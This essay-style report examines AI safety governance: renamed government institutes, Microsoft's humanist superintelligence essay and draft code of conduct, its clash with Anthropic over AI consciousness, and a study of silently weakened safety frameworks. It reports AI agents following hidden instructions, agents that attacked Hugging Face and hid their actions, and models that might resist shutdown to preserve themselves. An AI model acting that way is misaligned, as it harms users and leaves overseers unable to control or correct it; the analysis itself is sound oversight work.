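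They also left NIST in an odd position, since its framework still listed fairness as part of trustworthiness. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan recommended that NIST revise the framework to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. At the end of 2025, the published framework was still version 1.0, with all seven characteristics of trustworthiness. The recommendation would most obviously affect a passage recommending that organisations prioritise diversity and inclusion when they manage risk, and perhaps another on the environmental impact of training models. It did not mention the seven characteristics, so NIST could carry it out and keep "fair, with harmful bias managed" as one of them.

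### Two institutes with new names

Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes in November 2023, around the time of an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England. Both institutes dropped "safety" from their names in 2025. The British institute became the AI Security Institute in February, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June.

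| Institute | Tasks at the start | Announced changes in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| British | Test advanced models, do research on safety and share information; its subjects included misuse, effects on society and loss of control | A joint team with the Home Office on criminal misuse; no focus on bias or freedom of speech |
| American | Develop tests and guidance for safe AI, and standards for authenticating AI-generated content | Act as industry's main contact in government; test for cyber, biological and chemical risks; assess foreign models; oppose "burdensome" foreign regulation |

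When Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, announced the new name, he said that the institute's work "won't change" but also promised a "renewed focus". The two statements are easier to reconcile than they sound, because the work changed much less than the name. The institute had concentrated on severe risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons from the beginning, so dropping bias mostly ruled out work that it might have taken up later. It also continued to do research that few people would call security. In July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for alignment research, and that year its researchers published a very large study of how chatbots change people's political opinions.

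The American case is more mixed. When Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced the new name, he complained that people had used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security. But the centre continued voluntary testing with American developers and some of its earlier technical work. In January 2025, under its old name, the institute had published research on "agent hijacking", in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email so that an AI agent obeys them instead of its user. In September the renamed centre tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek for the same weakness. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were, on average, 12 times as likely as those based on leading American models to follow malicious instructions.

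That is ordinary safety research, and useful to anyone choosing a model, but the purpose of the office that did it had changed. The centre also measured how often DeepSeek's models repeated the Chinese government's claims, and Lutnick presented the results as proof that American AI was ahead. An office that must test American companies' products and also defend those companies against foreign regulators has a reason to publicise foreign rivals' failures more readily than American ones. The DeepSeek figures may be accurate, but readers would have more reason to rely on them if the centre published equally full reports on American models. It had begun to do so in late 2024, when it and its British counterpart released joint tests of models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

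## Humanist AI at Microsoft

In 2025, while Britain and the United States were removing "safety" from the names of their institutes, Microsoft introduced a new name for its safety philosophy. Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and now runs Microsoft's AI division, announced on 6 November that a new team would build "humanist superintelligence". Microsoft followed with a draft code of conduct for its own models in September 2026. Microsoft introduced "humanist" in an essay and added rules later, whereas Google and Anthropic attached their firmest promises to "responsible" at the start and later removed some of them.

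### Older meanings and rival names

Humanism originally meant the study of Greek and Roman literature, which scholars revived in Renaissance Italy. By the twentieth century it usually meant an ethical outlook based on reason and human welfare, without religious authority. "Human-centred AI" is newer and more practical. Stanford University opened an institute for it in 2019, and the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman defined it fairly precisely as design that aims for both a lot of automation and a lot of human control. A digital camera, for example, sets the focus and exposure, but the photographer decides what to photograph. Microsoft dates its own practice of "keeping humans at the center" to the first draft of its AI principles in 2016.

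By the time Suleyman chose "humanist", two other adjectives for superintelligence were already in use. Ilya Sutskever, who had led OpenAI's Superalignment team, co-founded a company called Safe Superintelligence in June 2024. The company announced "one goal and one product" and said it would sell nothing before it had built safe superintelligence. In a podcast interview in November 2025, Sutskever said the plan might change, partly because he had come to see more value in letting people experience powerful AI as it develops.

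Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, chose the name "personal superintelligence" in July 2025. He meant AI that helps each person pursue their own goals, and said that rivals instead wanted to automate all valuable work centrally. The name describes who directs the AI but gives little assurance of safety, because a person's goals could include fraud.

### The essay of November 2025

*Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) defines its goal as extremely advanced AI that always works in the service of people. This definition excludes very little, since no company says its AI will work against people. But some of Suleyman's descriptions of such AI are specific enough to compare with what Microsoft did next.

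The most distinctive claim was that humanist superintelligence would consist of systems that "tend towards the domain specific", such as one for medical diagnosis, rather than one system that beats people at everything. Suleyman argued that narrower systems are easier to contain, meaning to secure and control, and easier to align. This is plausible, because a system with knowledge only of tumours cannot plan a cyberattack. However, "tend towards" allows exceptions, including the essay's first application, a cheap AI companion with the broad role of helping everyone learn, act, be productive and feel supported.

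Suleyman also promised restrictions on autonomy and a "subordinate, controllable AI". He said developers should avoid harm first and accelerate second, and stressed that "the order is key". He also said AI would support and expand people's roles at work rather than take them away. The team's announcement, *MAI's Superintelligence Team is built to pursue a bold new vision* (Suleyman, 2025), similarly describes AI that "amplifies human potential, not replaces it". Suleyman rejected talk of a race to AGI.

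None of these claims came with a threshold, a deadline or a consequence. But Suleyman was unusually frank about the main difficulty, writing that nobody he had met, in any lab or government, had a reassuring answer to how to keep control of a system designed to keep getting smarter than people. He still described humanist superintelligence as AI that always serves human interests "regardless of the status of frontier safety and alignment research". If nobody knows how to control such a system, the only sure way to keep that promise is not to build one. Domain-specific systems were meant to avoid this problem, so it matters a great deal whether Microsoft builds them.

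The essay also had a commercial context, which Suleyman did not mention. Microsoft's earlier contract with OpenAI had barred Microsoft from pursuing AGI independently. A new agreement, announced on 28 October 2025, allowed it to do so alone or with other partners, and Suleyman introduced the team nine days later. Microsoft was entering the field late, and a distinctive name helps a latecomer recruit staff and attract customers. The timing doesn't make the name insincere, since Microsoft could hardly have set up the team earlier. But the team's announcement listed five areas for recruitment (pre-training, post-training, multimodal, infrastructure and products), and none was safety or containment, although some alignment work takes place in post-training, when developers shape how a model behaves.

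### What the draft code requires

Microsoft published its draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* on 14 September 2026 and gave the public six weeks to comment. The draft is 37 pages long (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Its overriding objective is for people to keep meaningful control over AI.

*Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the rules. The code has the highest authority, followed by the policies of operators (the organisations that build products on Microsoft's models) and then the preferences of users. Web pages, files, the output of software tools and messages from other AI systems have no authority by default.

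A model must never resist interruption, correction or shutdown, and must not hide its actions from human auditors. When it works alone, it needs an agreed stopping point, and it may not continue past that point or restart without new authorisation. It should have only the permissions the job requires, and should tell people before it starts any operation that will keep running.

For example, an accounting firm might have a model sort 10,000 old invoices overnight and stop at 6 a.m. At 3 a.m. the model opens an invoice containing the hidden instruction "email this folder to the following address". It should ignore the instruction, because a file has no authority. At 5 a.m. it finds an administrator's password, which would let it work twice as fast. It shouldn't use the password, because nobody gave it that level of access. At 6 a.m. it has to stop, even though 1,500 invoices are left.

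Microsoft's draft code of conduct says a model should fail at a task if success would meaningfully violate the code, and it counts such a failure as good behavior. BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) connects this rule to the fear that AI will go to dangerous lengths to complete a task. Suleyman's example, which he called "a warning shot", was the attack on Hugging Face that July by about 700 OpenAI agents, some of which tried to hide what they had done.

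The draft also sets absolute limits. *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that models must not help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carry out offensive cyber operations, or generate violent or sexually explicit content. A Ukrainian report, *Microsoft наказує своїм ШІ моделям не зламувати системи та не обманювати людей* (Сизов, 2026), adds deepfakes to the list. It also quotes a broader clause that forbids models to use deception, collusion or any other means to escape human control so that authorised people can no longer reliably direct them, change them or switch them off.

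The table compares the draft with the essay.

| Subject | Essay, November 2025 | Draft code, September 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generality | Systems "tend towards the domain specific" | Rules for all of Microsoft's own models, including a general reasoning model | Apparently dropped |
| Autonomy | Real restrictions, not specified | Stopping points, fresh authorisation, few permissions | Sharpened |
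| Human control | "Subordinate, controllable" AI | No resistance to correction or shutdown, no hiding from auditors | Sharpened |
| Harm before speed | Avoid harm, then accelerate | A model fails at a task rather than meaningfully violate the code | Sharpened for models, but not for the company |
| Jobs | Support human roles and do not take them away | Support people and do not replace them | Kept |
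| Order of authority | Not covered | The code, then operators, then users | New |
| Absolute limits | Not covered | Weapons, cyberattacks, deepfakes and others | New |
| Consciousness and rights | "Humans matter more than AI" | AI is "not conscious" and has no claim to welfare or rights | New |

Suleyman had acknowledged in the essay that less safe systems might develop faster and operate more freely, which implies that a humanist developer accepts some handicap. Under the draft code, Microsoft would accept a different handicap by giving up some completed tasks. It would probably lose some efficiency as well, because the draft requires models to communicate in ways people can understand, and two copies of a model might exchange information much faster in a notation no person could read. But reports on the draft mention no plan to give up generality.

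### Where the code applies

The code covers only the models that Microsoft AI develops itself, whose names begin with "MAI". Hennis points out that, according to the glossary, it does not extend to other models just because Microsoft uses or hosts them. This is a large exception, because Microsoft has long relied on OpenAI's models for its Copilot assistants and began offering Anthropic's in 2025. A programmer using GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, could switch from MAI-Code-1.1-Flash to another company's model during a project, and the code would apply only to the first model.

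The ban on offensive cyber operations could in principle cost Microsoft money, since armed forces carry out such operations and Microsoft signed a Pentagon contract in 2026. But the order of authority does not change any contract, as Hennis also notes. Microsoft could also supply a customer with models that the code does not cover.

Microsoft said in the draft code that it was not using the text to train models, and promised a revised version towards the end of 2026 to guide development from 2027. The consultation closed in late October, and no revised version seems to have appeared by early December. Microsoft also called the code a "north star" rather than a guarantee of how its models perform today.

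The timing matters more if Suleyman's forecasts are right. The draft opens by predicting that superintelligent AI will surpass people at most tasks within a decade. Lichtenberg (2026), in *No, you can’t make Claude or ChatGPT ‘suffer’*, reports that in December Suleyman expected models to exceed human performance by 2028 at the latest. On that forecast, Microsoft would have at most about two years to learn whether training on the code works.

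### General models and office work

Microsoft's products do not fit the promise of domain-specific AI very well. In September 2026, the latest models listed on Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI in practice* (2026) were for transcription, speech, images, code and reasoning. Most of these are specialised by the kind of material they handle, not by a problem such as cancer or clean energy. The reasoning model, MAI-Thinking-1, is for "the complex problems that matter most", which could come from many domains.

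A coding model is not narrow in the sense that matters for safety, even though writing code sounds like a single domain. Suleyman made the point himself in *Microsoft AI chief* (Herrera, 2026): "If you can write code, you can create all kinds of applications and systems." An agent can also write code to break into a server.

Even the essay's best example of a narrow system depends on general ones. MAI-DxO, Microsoft's diagnostic software, solved 85% of a set of difficult published medical cases, while doctors working without colleagues, textbooks or internet searches solved about 20%. The software organises general-purpose language models into something like a panel of physicians, and it got its best result with a model from OpenAI. A hospital might use MAI-DxO only for diagnosis, but that restriction comes from the software around the model, and the model itself can do much more.

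Microsoft may have learned that general models work better, even for specialised jobs. That would be a good reason to drop the claim, but Microsoft would need another solution to the problem that domain-specific systems were supposed to solve. The draft code looks like an attempt at one, because it is meant to control what a capable model does instead of limiting what it can do. This is a weaker form of protection. If training on the code fails, a general model might hack a bank despite being told not to, which a model that knows only about tumours could not do.

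The promise about autonomy is harder to test, since Suleyman never said how much autonomy would be too much. In November 2026 he described AI that improves AI as a dangerous capability. In *Really, really nervous*, Abhijith M B (2026) contrasted this with Microsoft's own efforts to build frontier AI and its introduction of AI agents in Windows 11. There is some tension here, but an agent that changes a computer's settings is very different from one that designs its successor, so Microsoft could sensibly sell such agents and still fear self-improving AI.

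Suleyman's statements about jobs are much harder to reconcile with the essay. In February 2026 he told the *Financial Times* that AI would fully automate most of the tasks of lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing staff within 12 to 18 months. In December, according to *Microsoft’s AI chief doesn’t believe in trickle-down economics* (Lichtenberg, 2026), he predicted that the gains from AI would spread faster than anything in history, but with a "painful adaptation" along the way.

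A prediction isn't a promise, and automating tasks doesn't necessarily abolish jobs. If software takes over 70% of the work of ten bookkeepers, their employer can keep all ten and take on more clients, or keep three. The employer makes that choice, and a model that follows the code perfectly will do the bookkeeping either way, so no rule about the model's behaviour can determine whether it has supported people or replaced them. Microsoft kept this claim in the draft, but hardly anything a model does could contradict it. To make the claim meaningful, Microsoft would have to promise something about its own conduct, such as publishing what happens to employment at its largest customers.

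### The dispute over Claude

Microsoft's sharpest difference with another developer is with Anthropic, over whether AI systems could be conscious or have moral status. In the draft, Microsoft calls its AI "not conscious" and rejects legal personhood for models as well as "the idea that models might deserve welfare, or be entitled to rights". As BNN Bloomberg notes, Anthropic writes in its comparable document, a constitution that describes how Claude should think and behave, that it is "deeply uncertain" whether Claude can develop sentience or moral status (interests that count for their own sake).

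Two days after Microsoft released the draft, *Microsoft AI chief says Anthropic is wrong about Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reported Suleyman's view that the way Anthropic trains Claude could make AI impossible to control. *Microsoft AI head calls out Anthropic for acting like Claude is conscious* (Roth, 2026) quotes him calling Anthropic's speculation about Claude's consciousness "really, really dangerous". TechRadar's *Microsoft's AI chief fires shots at Anthropic* reports his call for an "urgent public debate".

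Speculation about AI consciousness could make people less willing to control AI. In an August 2025 essay, Suleyman argued that AI which merely seems conscious would lead people to campaign for its rights and welfare. An engineer who believes that a model can suffer may hesitate to switch it off, and a court that recognised its rights might forbid the shutdown. Training that suggests to a model that it may have interests could also teach it to protect them, which would make it harder to control.

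The best statement of Anthropic's side is the constitution it published in January 2026, well before this criticism. Anthropic asks Claude to prioritize human oversight over its other values for now, including its ethical views. Claude may object to an instruction or refuse to take part in something it finds wrong, but it must not use deception or sabotage to avoid correction or shutdown. Anthropic explains its reasons at length because it expects a model that understands a rule to apply it better in situations nobody foresaw.

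The two companies ask for nearly the same behaviour on shutdown. They disagree about whether a model will accept control more reliably if its developer tells it that it has no interests, or if the developer leaves the question open and explains why control matters. Suleyman is right that the second approach carries a risk, since a model could reason from "I may matter" to "I should survive". But nobody has shown that models trained this way do so more often than models trained to deny having interests. The attack that Suleyman called a warning shot came from OpenAI's agents, so AI can evade control without Anthropic's kind of training.

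A developer can put humans first without sharing Microsoft's view of consciousness. A farmer can put people before cattle and still believe that cattle feel pain. Microsoft writes in the draft that "People matter more than AI", which could be true even if AI matters a little. A developer could accept both and still insist on the power to switch models off. Microsoft's rejection of welfare for AI is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

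Suleyman seems to hold a more moderate position than the draft. Landymore (2026) reports in *Microsoft AI CEO Says He's Open to Agents Deserving Rights* that in November 2026 Suleyman said he would consider rights for AI if he saw evidence that it was conscious. In December he still maintained that models are not conscious. The two statements are consistent, but the first conflicts with the draft's rejection of even the idea that models "might" deserve welfare. Microsoft could fix this in the revised version by stating that it sees no evidence of consciousness in its models and explaining what would count as evidence.

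It would also have to look for that evidence outside the models' own statements. If Microsoft trains a model to say that it is not conscious, researchers can learn nothing from its denials. Anthropic likewise cannot learn much by asking Claude, which is trained to express uncertainty.

### Rules for models and promises by the company

"Humanist" has gained content since November 2025. The essay contained almost nothing that a tester could use, but anyone with access to an MAI model could try to find out whether it obeys instructions hidden in a file or continues past its stopping point. Hennis advises companies to use the code in this way, as evidence of Microsoft's intentions against which they can compare a model's behaviour. (Microsoft has also extended the name to a magazine, The Humanist Review (2026), whose second issue came out in November.)

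However, the new content differs from a pause policy or a list of refusals because nearly every rule binds a model rather than Microsoft. If an MAI model resists shutdown, it has violated the code, but it isn't clear that Microsoft has broken any promise. The company undertook to publish a revised text and use it in training, and described the rest as a direction to aim for. This gives Microsoft a reasonable defence, since nobody can yet guarantee how a model will behave. It also means the code sets no consequence for failure, except that the model has failed at its task.

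Suleyman made his firmest promise about Microsoft's conduct in an interview for Bloomberg's *Microsoft Pledges to Create ‘Human Aligned’ Super Intelligence* (2025). He said the company would stop developing any system with "the potential to run away from us", and called this a novel position in the industry. But Anthropic had promised in 2023 to pause when its safeguards fell behind, and Microsoft had committed in its Frontier Governance Framework of February 2025 to pause development and deployment if it found a risk it could not sufficiently mitigate.

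Suleyman's answer commits Microsoft to stopping if a system might escape, but that condition is unworkable. Read strictly, it would already require Microsoft to stop, because Suleyman had written a month earlier that nobody knew how to guarantee control of a self-improving superintelligence. Under a looser reading, Microsoft can continue until someone at the company decides that a particular system might escape, but Suleyman did not say who would decide or what test they would use.

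In September 2026 Suleyman told Herrera that developers should coordinate and disclose how capable their models are to "responsible third parties", which could help with this. Amodei had just offered outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access at Anthropic, and Microsoft expressed support for evaluators of that kind. Suleyman said the obstacles include finding a neutral evaluator, defining its role, setting a start date and settling the details with regulators. These are real obstacles to an industry-wide scheme, but they need not stop Microsoft from letting an outside tester check its models against its own code. In the revised version, Microsoft could commit to publishing the results and not releasing any MAI model that resists shutdown during the tests.

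## How often developers weaken safety policies without saying so

Case histories cannot show how often developers weaken their promises, because they mostly cover revisions that upset somebody. For *Silent Revision* (September 2026), Zhu compared older and newer versions of frontier safety frameworks, promise by promise, using 43 texts from twelve developers. Zhu recorded whether each promise became weaker or stronger, and whether a reader could learn this from the developer's own account of the revision.

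### Matching old promises with new ones

Seven of the developers had issued at least two labelled versions, for nineteen revisions in total. Zhu traced twelve of them in full. Five others, all by Anthropic, came with a redline, and Zhu treated those as fully announced. The remaining two, Anthropic's version 2.1 and Google DeepMind's version 2.0, had no redline, and Zhu did not trace them.

For each commitment in the older text, Zhu looked for the passage in the newer text that governs the same thing, then classified the commitment as retained, strengthened, weakened, removed or relocated. A relocated commitment survived only in another document or as a recommendation. Zhu classified commitments that appeared only in the newer text as added.

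Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is a simple example. A safety case is a structured argument that a model's risks are acceptable. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind wrote that the safety case "will be updated" through revised threat models and red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. In version 3.0, from September 2025, safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary". If testers found a new way around a safeguard and the company left its safety case unchanged, it would break the promise in version 2.0 but would be allowed under version 3.0. On Zhu's scale of obligation, "will" and "must" rank highest, followed by "aim to" and "expect to", then "may".

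Another change in the same revision is harder to code. Under version 2.0, a model reached a threshold for AI research if it "can or has been used" to speed up AI development, with progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". Google DeepMind wrote "has been used" and "historical rates" in version 3.0, and announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions. Zhu coded the change as a weakening because the number had gone. By Zhu's rule about examples, losing "e.g. 2x" might not matter by itself, but the company also dropped the reference period and the word "can". A model that could double the pace of research, but had not yet been used to do so, would have crossed only the old threshold.

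### Announced and silent changes

Zhu counted a change as announced if someone who read only the developer's account would know that the commitment had changed and in which direction. Meta met this standard in 2026, when it wrote in its changelog that its measure for high-risk models had gone from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Microsoft met it only partly when it switched from reviewing its framework every six months to reviewing it at least every twelve. It described this as "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations", so readers could tell that the timetable had changed but not that the gap between reviews had doubled.

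A change is silent if the developer's account of its changes does not identify it even in general terms. OpenAI published a trial version of its framework in December 2023 and rewrote it in April 2025. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists twelve key changes, but none covers a footnote about models that OpenAI derives from an existing one by compressing it, training it further or training a smaller model to imitate it. If the original was below the "High" capability threshold, the derived model will "ordinarily not require additional safety measures" unless there is reason to believe that its capability has increased significantly. This rule is sensible for compressed copies, which are usually slightly less capable than the original, but riskier for models that are trained further, because training can add abilities that nobody suspects until they test for them.

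OpenAI also dropped a promise to "continue to enable external research and government access" without mentioning the change in the list. If it decides that a release warrants deeper testing, it will now have outsiders evaluate the model's dangerous capabilities "when available and feasible".

OpenAI did announce what may be a more important weakening. If another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the adjustment publicly and remain more protective than the other developer. For example, if a rival's safeguards blocked 80% of attempts to get help with a biological weapon and OpenAI's blocked 99%, OpenAI might be able to lower its rate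 to 95%, but not to 80%.

Zhu coded this provision as announced because the eleventh item in OpenAI's list covers it. That seems generous, because few readers would take the item as permission to lower safeguards. In it, OpenAI wrote that it would "clarify our focus on marginal risk" and described its approach to "maintaining responsible safeguards". OpenAI was much clearer in the accompanying post, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), where it wrote that "we may adjust our requirements". It also announced there that the framework would no longer cover the risk of AI persuasion, which Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported the next day.

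xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has never published an account of any of its revisions. In February 2025 it committed to having external red teams test its safeguards. By August it had dropped the external testing, and wrote only that it "may" give qualified outside teams unredacted versions of its publications. Reading a report is no substitute for attacking the model it describes.

### The results for each developer

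The table shows all twelve revisions that Zhu traced, with xAI's four combined. "Weakened" includes removed and relocated commitments. The last two columns cover all material changes, including additions. They show the share that the developer did not fully announce and the share that it did not identify at all.

| Revision | Weakened | Strengthened | Added | Not fully announced | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
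| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, trial version to 2 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, 2025 to 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% | 25% |
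| xAI, four revisions, 2025–26 | 43 | 23 | 22 | No account | No account |

Excluding xAI, the developers made 392 material changes. They fully announced 140, partly announced 134 and did not identify the other 118 (30%). Overall, 64% of the changes were not fully announced. When each company's revisions are combined, that share was 57% at OpenAI, 62% at Anthropic, 63% at Google DeepMind and 86% at Microsoft. The Microsoft figure is the least certain because it rests on only 21 changes.

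Zhu calculates no rate for xAI because xAI gave no account of its changes to compare with the text. This is logical, but it lets a company avoid a bad rate by explaining nothing. If xAI's 88 material changes count as silent, the overall shares rise to 71% and 43%.

The rates also depend on how finely one divides the text. If a company weakens three related promises in one section and mentions only one, two of the three changes are silent when counted separately, but readers have still been told that the section changed. When Zhu counted by section, the share not fully announced fell to 49%, and the silent share to 20%.

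Developers that wrote longer explanations did not disclose a much larger share of their changes. Anthropic's account of version 3.0, which dropped its promise to pause, ran to more than 14,000 words but omitted 27 of the 86 material changes, including the removal of a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Google DeepMind had the lowest rate of unannounced changes, with an account of only 358 words that listed six changes. Across the eight revisions with an account, developers that listed more items tended to leave fewer changes unannounced, though eight is too few to be confident about the pattern.

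As a check, Zhu also traced one of Anthropic's redlined revisions, from version 3.0 to 3.1. The redline showed all five material changes. Readers who saw only Anthropic's two written summaries would have missed one change and learned of another but not its direction.

### Whether developers also strengthened their promises

Zhu counts 230 of the 306 material changes to existing commitments (75%) as weakenings. That count includes 54 mixed changes, and excluding them lowers the share to 70%. Strengthening changes outnumbered weakening ones in three of the twelve revisions: Meta's, Google DeepMind's version 3.1 and one of xAI's.

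However, the 75% leaves out 173 new commitments, 57 of them from Meta. If each of those counts as a strengthening, developers strengthened their frameworks slightly more often than they weakened them, by 249 changes to 230. That count is too generous, because a new promise to write a report does not make up for weakening an old promise not to release a dangerous model. But it would also be wrong to say that three-quarters of all the changes weakened the frameworks.

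Developers were also less open about weakenings, leaving 70% of them partly or wholly unannounced, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Zhu thinks this fits Meyer and Rowan's theory better than Diane Vaughan's, since an organisation seeking legitimacy has reason to advertise what it adds. Vaughan, a sociologist who studied the Challenger space shuttle disaster, argued that nobody in a specialised organisation sees the whole picture. That could explain why people forget to list changes, but not why they would forget weakenings more often. Zhu draws no conclusion about anyone's intentions.

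The evidence that developers try to hide weakenings is more limited than it looks. They left 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings completely unmentioned, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and the comparison includes only 54 strengthenings, two of them from OpenAI. Developers were vaguer about the weakenings they did mention, but a developer that writes "we have made our procedures more flexible" may be hiding bad news or just summarising a long document.

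### How well the coders agreed

Zhu did the first round of coding with help from a Claude model, then checked the doubtful cases and a sample of the rest. Claude models later repeated the coding in several ways. In the most independent check, two other Claude models coded 50 commitments using the written rules. Zhu measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Even tentative conclusions usually require a value of at least 0.667.

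The two models' codes closely matched Zhu's on whether a change was material (0.94 and 1.00) and on what had happened to the commitment (0.92 for both), but matched much less closely on whether the developer had announced the change (0.59 and 0.60). Most of the disagreements were over whether an announcement was full or partial. For example, when Anthropic removed a promise to delete model weights in certain circumstances, it said it was adopting "more realistic unilateral commitments". Zhu first coded this as a partial announcement and later as a full one.

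The silent rate depends heavily on how disputed cases are classified. When Zhu re-examined those cases, the rate fell from 53% to 30%, mainly because many changes were reclassified from silent to partly announced. The share of changes not fully announced fell only from 67% to 64%, so it is the safer figure to quote.

Zhu was the only human who coded the changes. The other coders were all Anthropic models, and Anthropic's two revisions account for 42% of the changes used to calculate the rates. There is no sign that the models favoured Anthropic, whose rates are close to the average, but other people could easily check by repeating the work with the coding sheets and instructions Zhu has published.

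### Scoring the frameworks against a checklist

Counting changes means comparing a policy with its earlier version, so a developer that promised almost nothing has little to weaken. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) instead compares twelve frameworks with a fixed list of 65 criteria. It adapts the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and divides them into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process.

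Each criterion gets a score from 0% to 100%, where 0% means the developer does not mention it. One criterion is whether a developer states the maximum risk it will accept, for example as a number of deaths. A commitment worded as "we may consider" scores lower than one worded as "we will".

Anthropic scored highest overall, with 34% for version 2.2 of its policy, and OpenAI scored 33%. G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, came third with 24%, followed by Meta (21%), Google DeepMind (20%), Microsoft and Amazon (18% each), xAI and NVIDIA (16% each), Magic (11%), Naver (10%) and Cohere (8%). Stelling and colleagues disclose that they work or worked at SaferAI and that it helped write G42's framework.

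Low scores are partly to be expected when a young industry has to meet standards that others developed over decades. But a developer that copied the best existing answer to each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. No developer scored above 10% for searching for kinds of risk it had not already listed, or for setting a measurable target for its safeguards against misuse, such as letting through fewer than 1% of attempts to bypass them.

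Policies earn higher scores for detail as well as commitment. Amazon did best on protecting models from theft, largely because it described its security over nearly three pages. Stelling and colleagues also put Meta just ahead of Google DeepMind, whereas the website AI Lab Watch, which considers more than the frameworks, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. A policy can satisfy a criterion about capability thresholds even if the thresholds are far too high to be useful.

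xAI and Google DeepMind both revised their frameworks while the scoring was under way. Stelling and colleagues found that xAI had replaced "would" with "may" in several places. It had promised to notify law enforcement "immediately" in some emergencies, and now wrote "we may notify". Google DeepMind had named three internal councils that might review its decisions but replaced them with an "appropriate governance function". It had also listed the evidence it would use to monitor released models, including attempts at misuse, and cut this to "post-market monitoring". A new clause let it consider how much risk a model adds compared with competitors' models. Both companies lost points on the criteria affected.

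Zhu reached similar conclusions about these texts, but the two studies are not fully independent, because Zhu used some of the same passages as model cases for coding. They differ more over version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy. Stelling and colleagues cite it as proof that a developer can explain its changes openly, while Zhu found that Anthropic had not fully announced 58 of the changes. Both are right, because Anthropic argued candidly and at length for loosening its policy, but that argument did not list everything it had removed.

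### What a comparison of texts can miss

Counting gives every change the same weight, though a single addition may matter more than several lost details. By Zhu's count, OpenAI's 2025 revision weakened 30 commitments and strengthened two, making it one of the most one-sided. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review by AI Lab Watch, nevertheless calls the new text "clearly better", though still "totally inadequate". The reviewer thought it more sensibly organised and welcomed its attention to misaligned models inside the company, a danger the old version had covered in one sentence.

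It is also hard to judge whether replacing a number with a general phrase weakens a policy. In 2025, xAI's standard for releasing a system was a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, a test of whether models lie. In June 2026, it replaced this with unspecified criteria that include "a margin of security". Zhu counts this as a weakening, which is fair because outsiders can no longer check whether a system meets the standard. But a model that lied 45% of the time would have met the old standard, so xAI could now be applying a stricter one.

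People can disagree about how strong even a single policy is. In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) sorted OpenAI's provisions by whether they allow, encourage, request or demand an action. They concluded that OpenAI requests evaluations of a few risks and demands none, partly because its chief executive can act without the company's safety advisers, although the board may reverse the decision, and partly because the framework is materially only a PDF file. The point about the PDF applies to every voluntary policy, but a change from "will" to "may" still matters to an employee or journalist who wants to show that a company has broken its word.

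Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the usual summary of a model's tests and limits, despite having committed to share its evaluation results. Grok 4 had also exceeded the thresholds for cyberattack ability in xAI's draft framework. The final framework, published in August, no longer contained those thresholds.

In 2026, OpenAI's practice changed while the text of its safety framework stayed the same. The 2025 framework required the company to halt further development of a model with Critical capability until it had specified adequate safeguards. It also said that OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that its Astra model might have reached that level for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published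 eleven days later, reported a two-week pause in one type of training for the company's latest models intended for release. The largest planned run of that type was still on hold. New monitoring increased the computing needed for the work it covered by roughly 20%.

Most of these measures went beyond anything in the framework, and comparing versions would not have recorded them. But OpenAI still said it would update the framework later. It confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026) and, according to its *Safety overview* (2026), released the model two days later with stronger protections. The newest version of the framework in Zhu's collection is from 2025. OpenAI therefore seems to have missed its own expectation without changing the framework's text, and Zhu's method could not have detected this.

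## Who can hold a developer to a promise whose wording has changed

A voluntary safety framework carries no penalty of its own, so pressure to keep it has to come from outside the company. Anyone can criticise a developer in public. Attorneys general supervise charities, including the one that controls OpenAI, and regulators and investors can sue over deceptive statements. A few recent laws also let officials fine a developer for departing from its published framework. Rewriting a promise can defeat one kind of case while barely affecting another.

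### Public pressure and the White House commitments

Critics, journalists and employees can hold a developer to a promise without a legal right to sue, by showing other people what the company promised and what it did. This is easiest when the promise is precise and the evidence is public. The promises that AI companies made to the White House in 2023 were often imprecise, with no public evidence of whether the companies had kept them.

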